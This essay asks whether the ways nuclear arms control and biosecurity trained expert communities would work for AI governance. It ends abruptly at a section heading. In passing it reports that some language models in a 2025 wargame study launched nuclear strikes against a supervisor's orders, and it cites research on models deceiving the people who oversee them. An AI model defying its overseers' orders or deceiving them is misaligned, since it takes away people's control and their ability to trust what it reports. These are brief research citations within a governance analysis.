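# Where arms control and biosecurity models for building expertise fail to transfer to AI

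## How nuclear arms control and biosecurity trained their experts

AI governance is the work of deciding, through laws, standards and agreements between states, how people may build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Few specialists understand both the technology and how governments make decisions. Two older fields overcame the same shortage, at least for a time. Nuclear arms control tries to limit nuclear weapons by agreement between the states that own them. Biosecurity tries to keep dangerous organisms from causing mass harm, whether released deliberately or by accident. Both fields came to have technically trained people who advise ministers and sit on delegations, and those who want to train AI governance experts often cite them as models.

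A foundation with ten million dollars to build expertise on AI could pay universities to open research centres, place young graduates in government offices, send engineers to meet their Chinese counterparts, or fund research on how to check that a country is keeping an AI agreement. Arms control offers a precedent for each of these. But each precedent worked under particular conditions, including the support of a certain kind of employer or patron, and copying it may achieve very little where those conditions are missing.

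A field-builder is a person or funder who creates the programmes, jobs and institutions through which a new field gets its experts. The field's expertise-building model is the set of methods it uses to train, employ and connect those experts. A successful model produces what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share knowledge, standards of proof and a policy aim, and whom governments consult. In arms control, much of that community formed around verification, which is checking by technical means or inspection that a party keeps an agreement.

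### Five methods from the nuclear field

Arms control drew many of its technical experts from the state laboratories that designed the weapons. Herbert York directed the new laboratory at Livermore, California, from 1952 to 1958, and in 1979 he went to Geneva as chief US negotiator for a ban on all nuclear tests, according to Physics Today's *Obituary of Herbert Frank York* (2009). Michael May, Livermore's director from 1965 to 1971, later advised the team that negotiated a limit on the size of underground tests, according to a biographical note from the National Academies. In *Laboratory and arms control*, May and three Livermore colleagues called arms control an integral part of the laboratory's mission. These people had knowledge that diplomats could not get elsewhere. When American and Soviet experts met in 1958 to discuss whether anyone could police a test ban, Harold Brown, a future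 Livermore director, sat on the US technical advisory group. Livermore scientists then pointed out that a country could weaken a bomb's shock wave by a factor of 30 to 50 by firing it in a large underground cavity. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002), this became a key issue in the US negotiating position. Spotting the problem took experience in testing bombs, but the scientists' laboratory also depended on testing. Above all, the state kept paying these people when there was nothing to negotiate. The test-ban talks collapsed in 1961, and talks on a comprehensive ban resumed only in 1977. Long careers are less common now. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future*, a study of the US nuclear security workforce, cites a 2024 finding that median tenure across the weapons complex had dropped from 12 years to eight.

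Governments also paid outside scientists to work on verification itself. In September 1959 the US Department of Defense started a programme, soon called Vela, to detect and identify foreign nuclear explosions. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, today DARPA) ran it. The spending was large for the seismology of the day. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts it at $202 million for seismic work before 1970, not adjusted for inflation, with universities receiving around $6 million a year until 1983. DARPA's *Vela* adds that the agency ran workshops and funded projects in other countries, so the money built a community as well as instruments. In *Verification of Nuclear Arms Reductions*, Pregenzer and Dreicer (2009) describe a later use of such skills in the Group of Scientific Experts, the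 international body of seismologists that worked out the basic monitoring network for a comprehensive test ban. Vela had two advantages. Science could answer its central question, whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, and the question stayed open because the 1963 treaty that banned other tests still allowed underground ones. Vela's funder also had a stake in the result, though the funding was not always steady. ARPA's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975. In the 1990s a successor programme for universities had budget trouble every year, and the National Research Council reports that many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

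University centres for science and security grew out of a fear that the wartime generation of arms controllers would retire without successors. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, and McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation and a former national security adviser, shared this fear. In March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Harvard received about $3 million of it, Cornell $400,000 over five years, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an institute in Geneva also got grants. Harvard's centre took eleven fellows in its first year and more than 400 over the next 25 years. Ford added another $4 million in 1977, according to The Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. The programme depended heavily on Bundy, who made it a personal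 priority and bypassed the foundation's usual procedures. The model also needs universities to keep the posts going after the patron leaves, which has been its weakest point. Cornell accepted a Ford endowment in 1978 on condition that it add money of its own, but five years later one of its vice-presidents wrote in a memo that the university might be "delinquent" in its commitments. By 2003 the MacArthur Foundation was paying for a partial rescue, a $7 million-a-year programme that included five tenured posts. Frank von Hippel, a physicist and arms control expert at Princeton, knew of no new faculty appointment in the area since the end of the Cold War. He told Physics Today, for *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003), that physics departments did not regard nuclear weapons policy as physics.

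Scientists from rival states also met and learned how the other side's experts reasoned. The Pugwash conferences, private gatherings of scientists, began in 1957. The US and Soviet academies of sciences agreed on a formal exchange programme in 1959, a year after their governments had signed an agreement that provided for one, as the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) recounts. In early 1980 the American side broke off bilateral meetings. That May the US academy created the 16-member Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) to reopen the conversation. On 16 December 1980 the Secretariat of the Communist Party's Central Committee approved preliminary talks in Moscow for the following month, according to documents reproduced in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016). The Secretariat also told the Soviet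 academy to agree its delegates' names and instructions with a party department and the Foreign Ministry, then submit them for confirmation. The channel was therefore private only in a limited sense. It ran because both governments tolerated it and because the academy members who started it had access to the highest levels of both, as the trade site CBRNE Central notes. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* gives the shared language of science as another reason, since experts could take up subjects too sensitive for official talks. CISAC opened similar dialogues with China in 1988 and India in 1998.

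Early-career fellowships are the cheapest of the five methods and the easiest to copy. The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship began in 1987 with support from the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2015), and it gives recent graduates a salaried place for some months in a Washington peace and security organisation. The Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Impact* counts 222 fellowships so far, and 129 fellows have gone on to earn a master's degree, a doctorate or a law degree. The US government does the same on a larger scale. About 85% of the more than 750 alumni of the graduate fellowship at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons complex, took jobs with ties to national security. The Stimson Center also describes a university consortium, dating from 2011, that has supported 637 students, 306 of whom went on to nuclear security jobs. These are the programmes' own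 counts, and they do not show how many of the same people would have followed the same path without a fellowship. Fellowships work when there are jobs for fellows afterwards. Many Scoville fellows stay on with their hosts, but many of the 41 organisations where fellows have worked have since closed or shut their Washington offices.

The methods also supported one another, which a field-builder who picks only one may miss. York and May both learned the technical side in a laboratory first. York then joined the Pugwash meetings in 1969 and founded a University of California institute on global conflict in 1983. May became a member of CISAC and co-directed Stanford's centre for international security.

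### How biosecurity differed

No single kind of employer did for biosecurity what the weapons laboratories did for arms control. The field has always been small, and its people sit in public health agencies, universities, hospitals and companies. One of its best-known programmes, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*, takes people with a graduate degree, current doctoral students, or applicants with three years of work in national security, public health, medicine, biotechnology, laboratory sciences, global health or a related field. The fellowship is part-time and lasts ten months, according to *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities*, a list the Hertz Foundation drew up after a forum in September 2025. The list also includes a non-resident fellowship of up to a year on ending bioweapons programmes and a short "bootcamp" for people in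 mid-career, with an online course and two days in person. Programmes like these build on a profession the participant already has, adding policy knowledge and contacts.

Biosecurity lacked much of the demand for verification that had kept seismologists busy. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no verification system, so there was no inspectorate to staff and no treaty body that needed better instruments. Part of the difficulty, by Livermore's own account, is that controlling materials does less to stop biological weapons than nuclear ones, because the starting materials have many legitimate uses. University posts were as hard to find as in the nuclear field. Von Hippel's complaint about physics departments extended to molecular biology departments, which he said did not see biological weapons policy as molecular biology.

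Money came from a few funders and tended to arrive after emergencies, above all after the anthrax letters of 2001. In autumn 2001 two foundations, W. Alton Jones and Merck, stopped funding international security work, which left both fields with fewer sources of grants. MacArthur's new programme also covered biological questions and funded a Carnegie Mellon project on how well sterilisation destroys anthrax spores. Biosecurity also drew some expertise from the nuclear field. Livermore extended its analysis of foreign weapons programmes to chemical and biological ones, and in 1999 its engineers unveiled a portable device that could identify a biological agent in under 30 minutes. The National Academies' collaborations with Chinese virologists on biosafety are a biological counterpart to the meetings between rival states.

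### AI governance training in 2026

Training for AI governance looks more like biosecurity's than the nuclear field's, and some programmes serve both AI and biosecurity. The Horizon Fellowship, which appears on the Hertz Foundation's biosecurity list, pays early- and mid-career professionals to spend up to two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank in Washington, working on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. An older programme, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), places scientists and engineers in the federal government for a year, and some of them work on AI. In Britain, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, runs fellowships of about three months for people who want to try policy research.

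The UK and US governments have set up bodies that employ full-time technical staff to work on AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It also began as a safety institute and changed its name in June 2025. These institutes are the field's closest equivalent to the state laboratories, though they test models that others build.

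Independent evaluators do related work outside government. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long a task an AI model can finish by itself. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Young researchers can learn hands-on testing at these organisations. This skill is partly tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice because written instructions do not fully convey it.

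### Where AI differs

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She sorts them by the problem they address: the early control of a new technology, international strategy, institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules. Training experts is not one of her categories, and expert communities come up only in passing, as a fallback where formal verification proves too hard. So most of the dispute over the nuclear analogy concerns treaties and agencies, in particular whether AI should have a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. An objection that rules out a new inspectorate may not apply to a fellowship or a university centre. Hatz also argues that differences do not invalidate a comparison, because finding out why a nuclear policy would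 fail for AI is itself useful. A difference becomes a disanalogy only when it weakens the particular lesson being drawn.

Four differences matter most for training. One is who holds the knowledge. York and May trained in government laboratories with government money, whereas the people who know most about advanced AI work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Another is how quickly knowledge goes out of date. In 1979 York could still use much of the weapons physics he had learned in the 1950s, but an AI expert's knowledge of the best current models may be out of date within months.

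Secrecy also works differently in AI. The nuclear states classify weapons design and restrict it to people with a security clearance, a government's permission for a named person to see classified information. Governments classify little of what matters about AI. Companies keep a good deal of it confidential, but outside experts cannot apply for a clearance to see it. Hatz's list of recurring differences omits this one; the works she reviewed discuss secrecy mainly as a choice that scientists faced in the 1930s and 1940s. Nuclear weapons also have a chokepoint, a scarce physical input whose control limits what anyone can build, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection, depend on counting that material, so the agency knows what to teach an inspector. AI has no obvious equivalent. The usual candidate is compute,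 the computing power and specialised chips that developers use to train and run their models.

A fifth difference, found in the literature, is the lack of agreement about the danger of AI. After the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, even governments with almost nothing else in common understood what an atomic bomb does to a city. Several works in Hatz's review compare that shared understanding with the present disagreement about how dangerous AI is or will become. This matters for building expertise because a government that doubts the danger has less reason to consult experts once they are trained.

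## The case for building AI governance expertise the same way

Supporters of the arms control model reply that experts can be useful before governments agree on a danger. Much of their evidence comes from *The emergence of cooperation*, a history by the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992). It argues that a community of American strategists and scientists worked out the idea of nuclear arms control, that the US government adopted it, and that Soviet experts and officials then came to accept much of it. Nobody had seen a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on specialists' theories and models to picture one. Nobody has yet seen an AI disaster on the scale that worries AI governance specialists, so leaders may again depend on people who have thought the problem through.

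### How the idea reached Moscow

In the 1940s many scientists who feared the bomb wanted to abolish it or hand it to an international authority, as the United States proposed at the United Nations in 1946. Strategists in the 1950s started from a narrower problem. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles. If each side fears losing its weapons that way, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling and others concluded that two enemies could share an interest in removing that incentive. Adler cites the strategist Colin Gray, who dated the invention of modern arms control theory to 1958–60.

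The theory seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles or defend its own cities, because either step could make Soviet leaders quicker to shoot. Most senior officers found this odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. Civilian readers were more enthusiastic. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn 1960 issue to arms control, and the 20,000-copy first printing of an enlarged edition, published in early 1961, sold out.

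Officials then chose among the ideas on offer, a step Adler calls political selection. Herbert York of Livermore and Jerome Wiesner of MIT, both members of the community, already sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. Wiesner had earlier directed the staff of a government study of how to protect the country, and the work convinced him that no defence could prevent terrible American losses in a global nuclear war. In March 1969 Schelling told a congressional committee that the safety of retaliatory weapons had become the main criterion for designing an agreement with Moscow. He attributed the change partly to technology and partly to a decade of talking, writing, hearings and negotiation.

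Soviet experts took longer to persuade. RAND analysts reported in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in the technical approach to arms control, and in November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what looked like an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, a defence against incoming missiles. American scientists kept making their case at private meetings. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann took a paper on missile defence and the arms race to the Pugwash conference at Udaipur, India, in January 1964. A Soviet-American study group named after the Harvard chemist Paul Doty began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited such defences. Adler regards the treaty as the embodiment of the American theory.

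He treats ideas as only part of the explanation and lists other Soviet motives, among them fear of the American lead in technology, a wish to codify parity with the United States, and the hope of saving money. Cameron (2020) goes further in *What History Can Teach*, arguing that the search for stability alone cannot explain the negotiations, since both governments also wanted to contain threats to their joint dominance.

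Adler's sequence gives field-builders a reason to start early, because officials can only select ideas that somebody has already worked out. Arms control theory dates from 1958–60, the Cuban missile crisis made Soviet leaders more receptive in 1962, and the treaty followed in 1972. A foundation that waited until formal talks began in 1969 would have been funding beginners when others had already debated the subject for a decade. For AI, this means funding experts now, while governments still disagree about the risk.

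The community did not have to be united, either. Adler found that it was several factions with enough common ground to stand together against their rivals. Some scientists who would have preferred disarmament backed arms control as a temporary measure. This ought to encourage people in AI governance, where researchers worried about superintelligent systems and those worried about present weapons often want different things.

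All of this rests on one success, though. The failed test-ban talks had well-prepared specialists too, so having experts ready does not create the opening for an agreement. Adler was also close to the community he studied, and his history, though it may well be right, is one that community would have liked to read about itself. Part of his research money came from Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, which grew out of the Ford Foundation's 1973 grant, and Schelling was among those who commented on the work.

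### From missiles to military AI

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, extended the argument to AI in weapons. One of his three lessons from nuclear history is that organised epistemic communities "can effectively catalyze arms control". If "catalyze" is read literally, this is a fairly modest claim that experts can hasten an agreement governments already have some reason to want. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, draws a similar parallel with the expert communities whose knowledge supported nuclear safeguards.

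Another of Maas's lessons complicates building such a community. He expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from how the parts of a complex system interact, even when nobody makes a gross mistake. He therefore thinks assurances of "meaningful human control" over such systems are largely inadequate. An expert community that adopted human control as its common aim would unite behind a weak standard. Maas's third lesson is that states can slow the spread of a weapon by building norms against it into their institutions. He accepts that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways but still considers the lessons essential.

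Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, have since taken the case to AI researchers. They wrote *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* for the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. They want AI researchers to learn how arms control experts think about agreements, deterrence, verification and strategic stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. They also want researchers to lead the technical work that a future agreement would need.

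Fujimoto and Benz's best illustration comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. By their account, Russia had two missiles that looked identical from outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25, and the treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, with little disruption to the bases. Its designers had to understand both warheads and what a military commander would tolerate from foreign inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz want some AI researchers to acquire the same mix of skills.

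Fujimoto and Benz call existing arms control unprepared for AI mainly because AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements nuclear inspectors make, which another trained expert can check against an objective standard. Nobody can yet inspect an AI model and establish that it will not make a disastrous decision in a crisis. Interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internal structure how it reaches its outputs, does not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz also point to experiments in which language models played national leaders. In a 2024 study of five models, every one showed some escalation of the simulated conflict. In a 2025 study of 12 more, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those models are now old and the settings were games, so the results are poor evidence about any system that an army uses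 today, but the verification problem exists regardless of them.

A second reason concerns diplomacy. When a military accident looks like an attack, governments usually ease tensions by explaining what happened and showing evidence. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that this would work after an AI failure, because developers often cannot say convincingly why a model failed or promise that it will not fail again. Training more diplomats will not help much if the engineers have no explanation to give them.

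They also accept that it may be too early for AI arms control. In the meantime they favour confidence-building measures, in which rivals reduce risk through openness without agreeing to limits. They name the Pugwash conferences as a precedent for meetings between specialists from different disciplines, and they pass on a proposal that the leading AI conferences help build consensus on policy. They go beyond Adler in suggesting that AI models might themselves take part in international expert communities and help manage conflicting aims. They describe this idea as understudied, and it is in some tension with their own warning that models can deceive the people supervising them.

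Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that arms control may not have worked as well as they assume. It can expose a country's weaknesses to an enemy. Some scholars think it can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power, and others think it cannot change conflicting interests at all. Verification can also fail, as it did under the BWC, when research is spread across many companies and countries and most of it has peaceful uses, and they expect military AI to be harder still. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, and that if agreements prove too risky, the best course is to develop AI cautiously and keep talking. Urgency is a good reason to try, but it does not make verification more feasible. Their reply is a better argument for training people, since a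 government that cannot yet verify an agreement still needs staff who understand the problem.

Fujimoto and Benz work for a state laboratory, in the kind of job the old model created, although they make clear that the views are their own. Their employer stands to gain if governments spend more on verification research. Yet, unlike York's colleagues at Livermore, they have to ask people outside the laboratory to take the lead. Fujimoto and Benz propose research topics and meeting places but do not say who would pay the researchers' salaries.

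### Recruiting nuclear specialists

Writing for the European Leadership Network, which works on European security, Andrew Jones argues in *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025) that nuclear policy experts should move into AI because they understand technologies with both civil and military uses, know how crises escalate, and have experience building norms between rivals. They could explain nuclear risks to AI companies and help them improve their voluntary frameworks for preventing catastrophic misuse. They could also invite company staff to policy workshops and to unofficial diplomatic meetings, which bring together outside experts, sometimes with officials. Jones cites evidence that AI experts trust non-governmental and international organisations more than private companies, which he sees as an opening for nuclear specialists.

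He concedes that nuclear weapons are unique and that there are "compelling arguments" that their governance will not suit AI, which lacks state control and reliable means of verification and is harder to contain. But he argues that a novel challenge is a reason for experienced people to step forward. His claim that nuclear governance has prevented any further use of the weapons is weaker, because nobody can say how much of the peace came from treaties and how much from individuals like Stanislav Petrov. Fujimoto and Benz recount how Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in September 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it up the chain of command.

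Jones proposes workshops and dialogue but not a course to teach nuclear specialists how developers train and test AI models. Such a course would draw its students from a field that is struggling to keep its own staff, as falling tenure across the US weapons complex shows. The end of New START may free some treaty specialists for other work, but it also leaves them with less recent success to cite.

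### People, methods and institutions

A reader can accept Jones's case and reject much of the rest, because "copying arms control" covers separate claims about people, methods and institutions.

The claim that people can move into AI governance from other fields is the easiest to defend. Arms control also recruited outsiders, such as Wohlstetter, who trained as a logician, and Schelling, an economist. Physicists brought knowledge of the weapons, and economists brought a way of reasoning about conflict. A nuclear negotiator who moves into AI would do the economists' job and would need colleagues who know the models as well as physicists like York knew bombs.

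A field-builder can copy the methods without hiring nuclear specialists, and use them to train people who have worked only in AI. Maas's lesson about expert communities and the appeal to Pugwash are both arguments for copying the methods.

The claim about institutions is the most ambitious. Jones, for example, sees a parallel between controls on AI exports and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their exports of nuclear technology. A supporter of AI fellowships does not have to defend the claim about institutions, and Fujimoto and Benz expect that AI will need new ones. In practice the claims are harder to separate, because the institutions supplied the jobs that made the training worthwhile.

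People who want to copy these methods therefore have to show that the methods worked for reasons that also hold for AI. They worked partly because Wiesner and York could put their case to the president's own committee, and partly because the theory of 1960 was still good enough to guide a treaty in 1972.

Shared standards of proof are the hardest to judge, since Fujimoto and Benz find that AI experts have none for evidence from inside a model. If arms controllers trusted one another because they could measure neutrons and earth tremors, AI governance experts have to invent their own instruments before they can form the same kind of community. But Wohlstetter and Schelling reasoned about a war that nobody had fought, and no instrument could test their conclusions. If such theory was enough to hold the arms control community together, an AI governance community could start with existing experts.

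## The case that these models mislead, and the case for borrowing parts

Existing experts may also bring the wrong theory. Someone who has spent twenty years on nuclear treaties will tend to look for AI's version of a treaty, and several critics doubt that a useful version exists. They mainly criticize the idea of an "IAEA for AI", which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had both put forward by mid-2023.

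### Objections to the nuclear model

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the London policy institute Chatham House, argue that inspections like the IAEA's would not work for AI. The special materials in a bomb give off signatures so distinctive that a routine inspection can detect minute traces, whereas AI is essentially software with uses across the whole of society. They also object to comparing AI's dangers with those of nuclear weapons. In June 2023 they saw no hard evidence that AI threatened humanity, and they thought talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that researchers had already documented, especially among ethnic minorities and in developing countries. They wrote before the UK AISI existed, and the evidence on danger may have changed since, but their argument about materials does not depend on the date.

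In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that AI and nuclear weapons differ in strategic value. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so what matters is whether a state has one. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as it does for combustion engines or aircraft carriers. They describe the non-proliferation system, centred on the IAEA, as in effect an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. They think no AI input, including chips, meets that condition. They allow that a superintelligent system might one day give its creator a lasting lead, but they call the idea unproven. Their most important objection for a funder is that nuclear-style bodies take time and money away from more practical work.

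Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison accept many of the same facts but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of the bomb. AI is digital, so inspectors can't count it as they count missiles, and its main advances happen in people's heads. It also moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. FIIA estimates that the non-proliferation treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. Yet Kissinger and Allison call the lessons of the nuclear era, suitably adapted, the best guidance available. They want American and Chinese scientists to advise both leaders through unofficial diplomacy, and they expect that the world will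 eventually need an agency comparable to the IAEA. Allison (2024), in *National Insecurity of AI*, still told readers to "consult history" and recommended the joint article as a starting point.

The two camps disagree partly because they have different parts of arms control in mind. Afina and Lewis are thinking of inspectors, while Kissinger and Allison are thinking mostly of two hostile governments that found some shared interests.

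### From treaties to training

The critics do not draw conclusions about training, so the next few paragraphs are inferences from their arguments. If they are right about the institutions, a training programme modelled on those in the nuclear field could teach the wrong skills, place people with the wrong employers, and prepare them for institutions that may never exist.

The problem is easiest to see in the skills each model requires. IAEA inspectors learn to account for nuclear material. Afina and Lewis would prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. Its staff would have to judge evidence produced by the company under review. Kahn and Horowitz favour standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which would need engineers willing to draft technical rules and argue about them in committee. Klyman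 and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, suggest limiting what states do with AI, on the model of the US-Soviet agreement that restrained dangerous manoeuvres at sea. The right teacher for that approach might be a naval officer or a maritime lawyer. A nuclear syllabus also leaves out commercial motives. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons have purely military value, while AI has enormous military and commercial value. Students who learn only about deterrence will not understand why companies behave as they do.

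The employers differ for the same reason. The nuclear field sent its recruits to defence departments, foreign ministries and weapons laboratories. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models produced by companies in 2023 and two by governments. Recruits may therefore learn more from a placement inside a company, or with a regulator that deals with companies every day, than from a year in an arms control bureau.

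Training people for a particular agency is also risky because governments may never create it. The BWC, for example, never acquired an inspectorate. Even if governments did create an IAEA for AI, it might copy the form of the original without its "epistemic foundation", according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Its inspectors would then have nothing reliable to measure. The agency would probably also come late, since the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. People who train as AI inspectors this year might therefore wait much of their careers for the job.

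These inferences apply most strongly to training that assumes a specific institution, and hardly at all to general training. A year in a congressional office teaches someone how laws get made, whichever agency ends up enforcing them. Funding seismologists, as the Vela programme did, was less risky than training inspectors would have been, because seismologists could use their methods to study earthquakes if no treaty came. A funder who takes the critics seriously should probably start with skills that have a second use, such as testing models, which companies and regulators need with or without an international agreement.

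Some of the critics' own careers suggest that nuclear training does not lock people into nuclear thinking. Afina works at the UN's institute for disarmament research, and Kissinger was the president's national security adviser when the ABM Treaty was signed, yet both clearly set out how AI differs from nuclear weapons. However, a few prominent people are weak evidence about the average graduate.

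### Borrowing parts

Hatz's review of 43 studies is the best support for the middle position. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work on AI that drew on nuclear subjects, then checked the reference lists of what she found. She kept studies that explicitly used the nuclear record to draw conclusions about AI. She dropped those that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendation for AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as autonomous weapons. These rules make sense for a review of lessons, but they bias the sample, because writers who think the comparison is worthless have little reason to study a nuclear case closely enough to be included.

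One of her four groups of studies covers the early control of a new technology, including the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt, before the atomic bomb existed, to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret. The group on domestic safety rules is fairly optimistic and the most closely related to training. Some of its authors examined how the US regulators of nuclear power and aviation work, and concluded that an AI regulator would need staff with deep technical expertise. People who cite arms control as a model for training usually overlook this lesson from the nuclear power industry.

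Hatz defends imperfect comparisons by pointing to how authors use them. Some take vocabulary from the nuclear case, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did when they reworked mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed itself. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals hold back because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Other authors use the record as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal of 1946 because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent, and a plan that freezes one country's lead in AI would probably look no fairer to its rivals. The 1946 proposal can also prompt policy ideas, because an ambitious plan for AI is harder to call absurd when the United States once offered something as sweeping for nuclear weapons.

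This material could form a syllabus in which students learn how Schelling reasoned about crises and study the 1946 plan, the collapsed test-ban talks and the ABM Treaty. FIIA, which also takes a middle view, would add graduated reciprocation, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps trying to persuade the others to match it. Such a course needs a good historian and some reading time, and it costs little. But the case for the course doesn't settle whether a foundation should endow a professorship. That depends on whether a method will work a second time, and the differences between the fields matter much more to that decision than Hatz's defence allows.

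Comparing several precedents is another way to avoid copying the nuclear one whole. Vermeer's RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same ways, and because they differ so much from one another. He rates each on four characteristics.

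| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "no" for military uses of genetic engineering refers to the field around 1975, and Vermeer cautions that both the technology and the threat have changed since then.

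Vermeer describes three ways AI could develop, each with a different precedent for governing it. If AI proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can track, parts of nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks turn out to be small, he prefers the internet model, in which the US government funded the early research and then left the standards to engineers. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, he looks to genetic engineering, whose researchers worked out safety rules with the help of bodies they trusted, such as the National Academies. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* favors comparing AI to the internet and related technologies. It classes even artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level abilities, as another information technology.

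A field-builder can read Vermeer's scenarios as three hiring plans, though he does not present them that way. The nuclear scenario needs government staff who can verify an agreement, the internet scenario needs engineers who write standards, and the genetic engineering scenario needs scientists whom other scientists will listen to. Nobody knows which scenario will come about, so the organisers of a programme that trains only verifiers may be underestimating the risk of training the wrong people.

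Vermeer uses encryption as a warning about how a government treats experts it does not employ. Before the 1970s the US government had a monopoly on cryptography, much as it did on bomb design. Then academics with government research grants invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, tried to stop the research funding but failed. It also told an engineers' association that a symposium on cryptography would break arms-export rules. The press reported this, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began talking openly with academics, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research.

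The agreement did not last. Officials failed to keep up the conversation, companies felt shut out, and by the late 1990s the government had dismantled most of its export restrictions. The restrictions had cost American software firms some sales, left weak encryption in products for years afterwards, and made many people distrust the NSA. The state's own cryptographers were no less skilled than before, but others now had the skill too, and the government consulted them only for a while. The history of the weapons laboratories contains no such warning, because their knowledge never spread outside the state to the same extent.

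### A test for each method

Vermeer ends with Maas's line that half the lessons of history are wrong and nobody knows which half. Neither they nor the other authors offer a way to tell which lessons about training are right. The following sections therefore use a new test, made up of four questions about each method.

1. What condition made the method work in the older field?
2. Does AI governance meet that condition?
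3. If it does not, what could replace the condition?
4. How would failure show, and how soon?

The test starts with conditions because a programme's visible features are easy to copy and may not matter. The visible features of a fellowship are a stipend and a desk in Washington, but the nuclear fellowships depended on hosts that could offer a job afterwards. The test also asks what could replace a missing condition, so that a difference between the fields does not settle the argument too early. It asks about failure because the older programmes' alumni counts could not answer that question.

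The test is weakest at its first step, naming the condition that made a method work. Hatz reports that historians of nuclear policy have one case and cannot rerun it, so this is always a matter of judgement. It helps a little to compare two programmes that had the same patron but different outcomes, as happened with university centres.

### University centres, worked through

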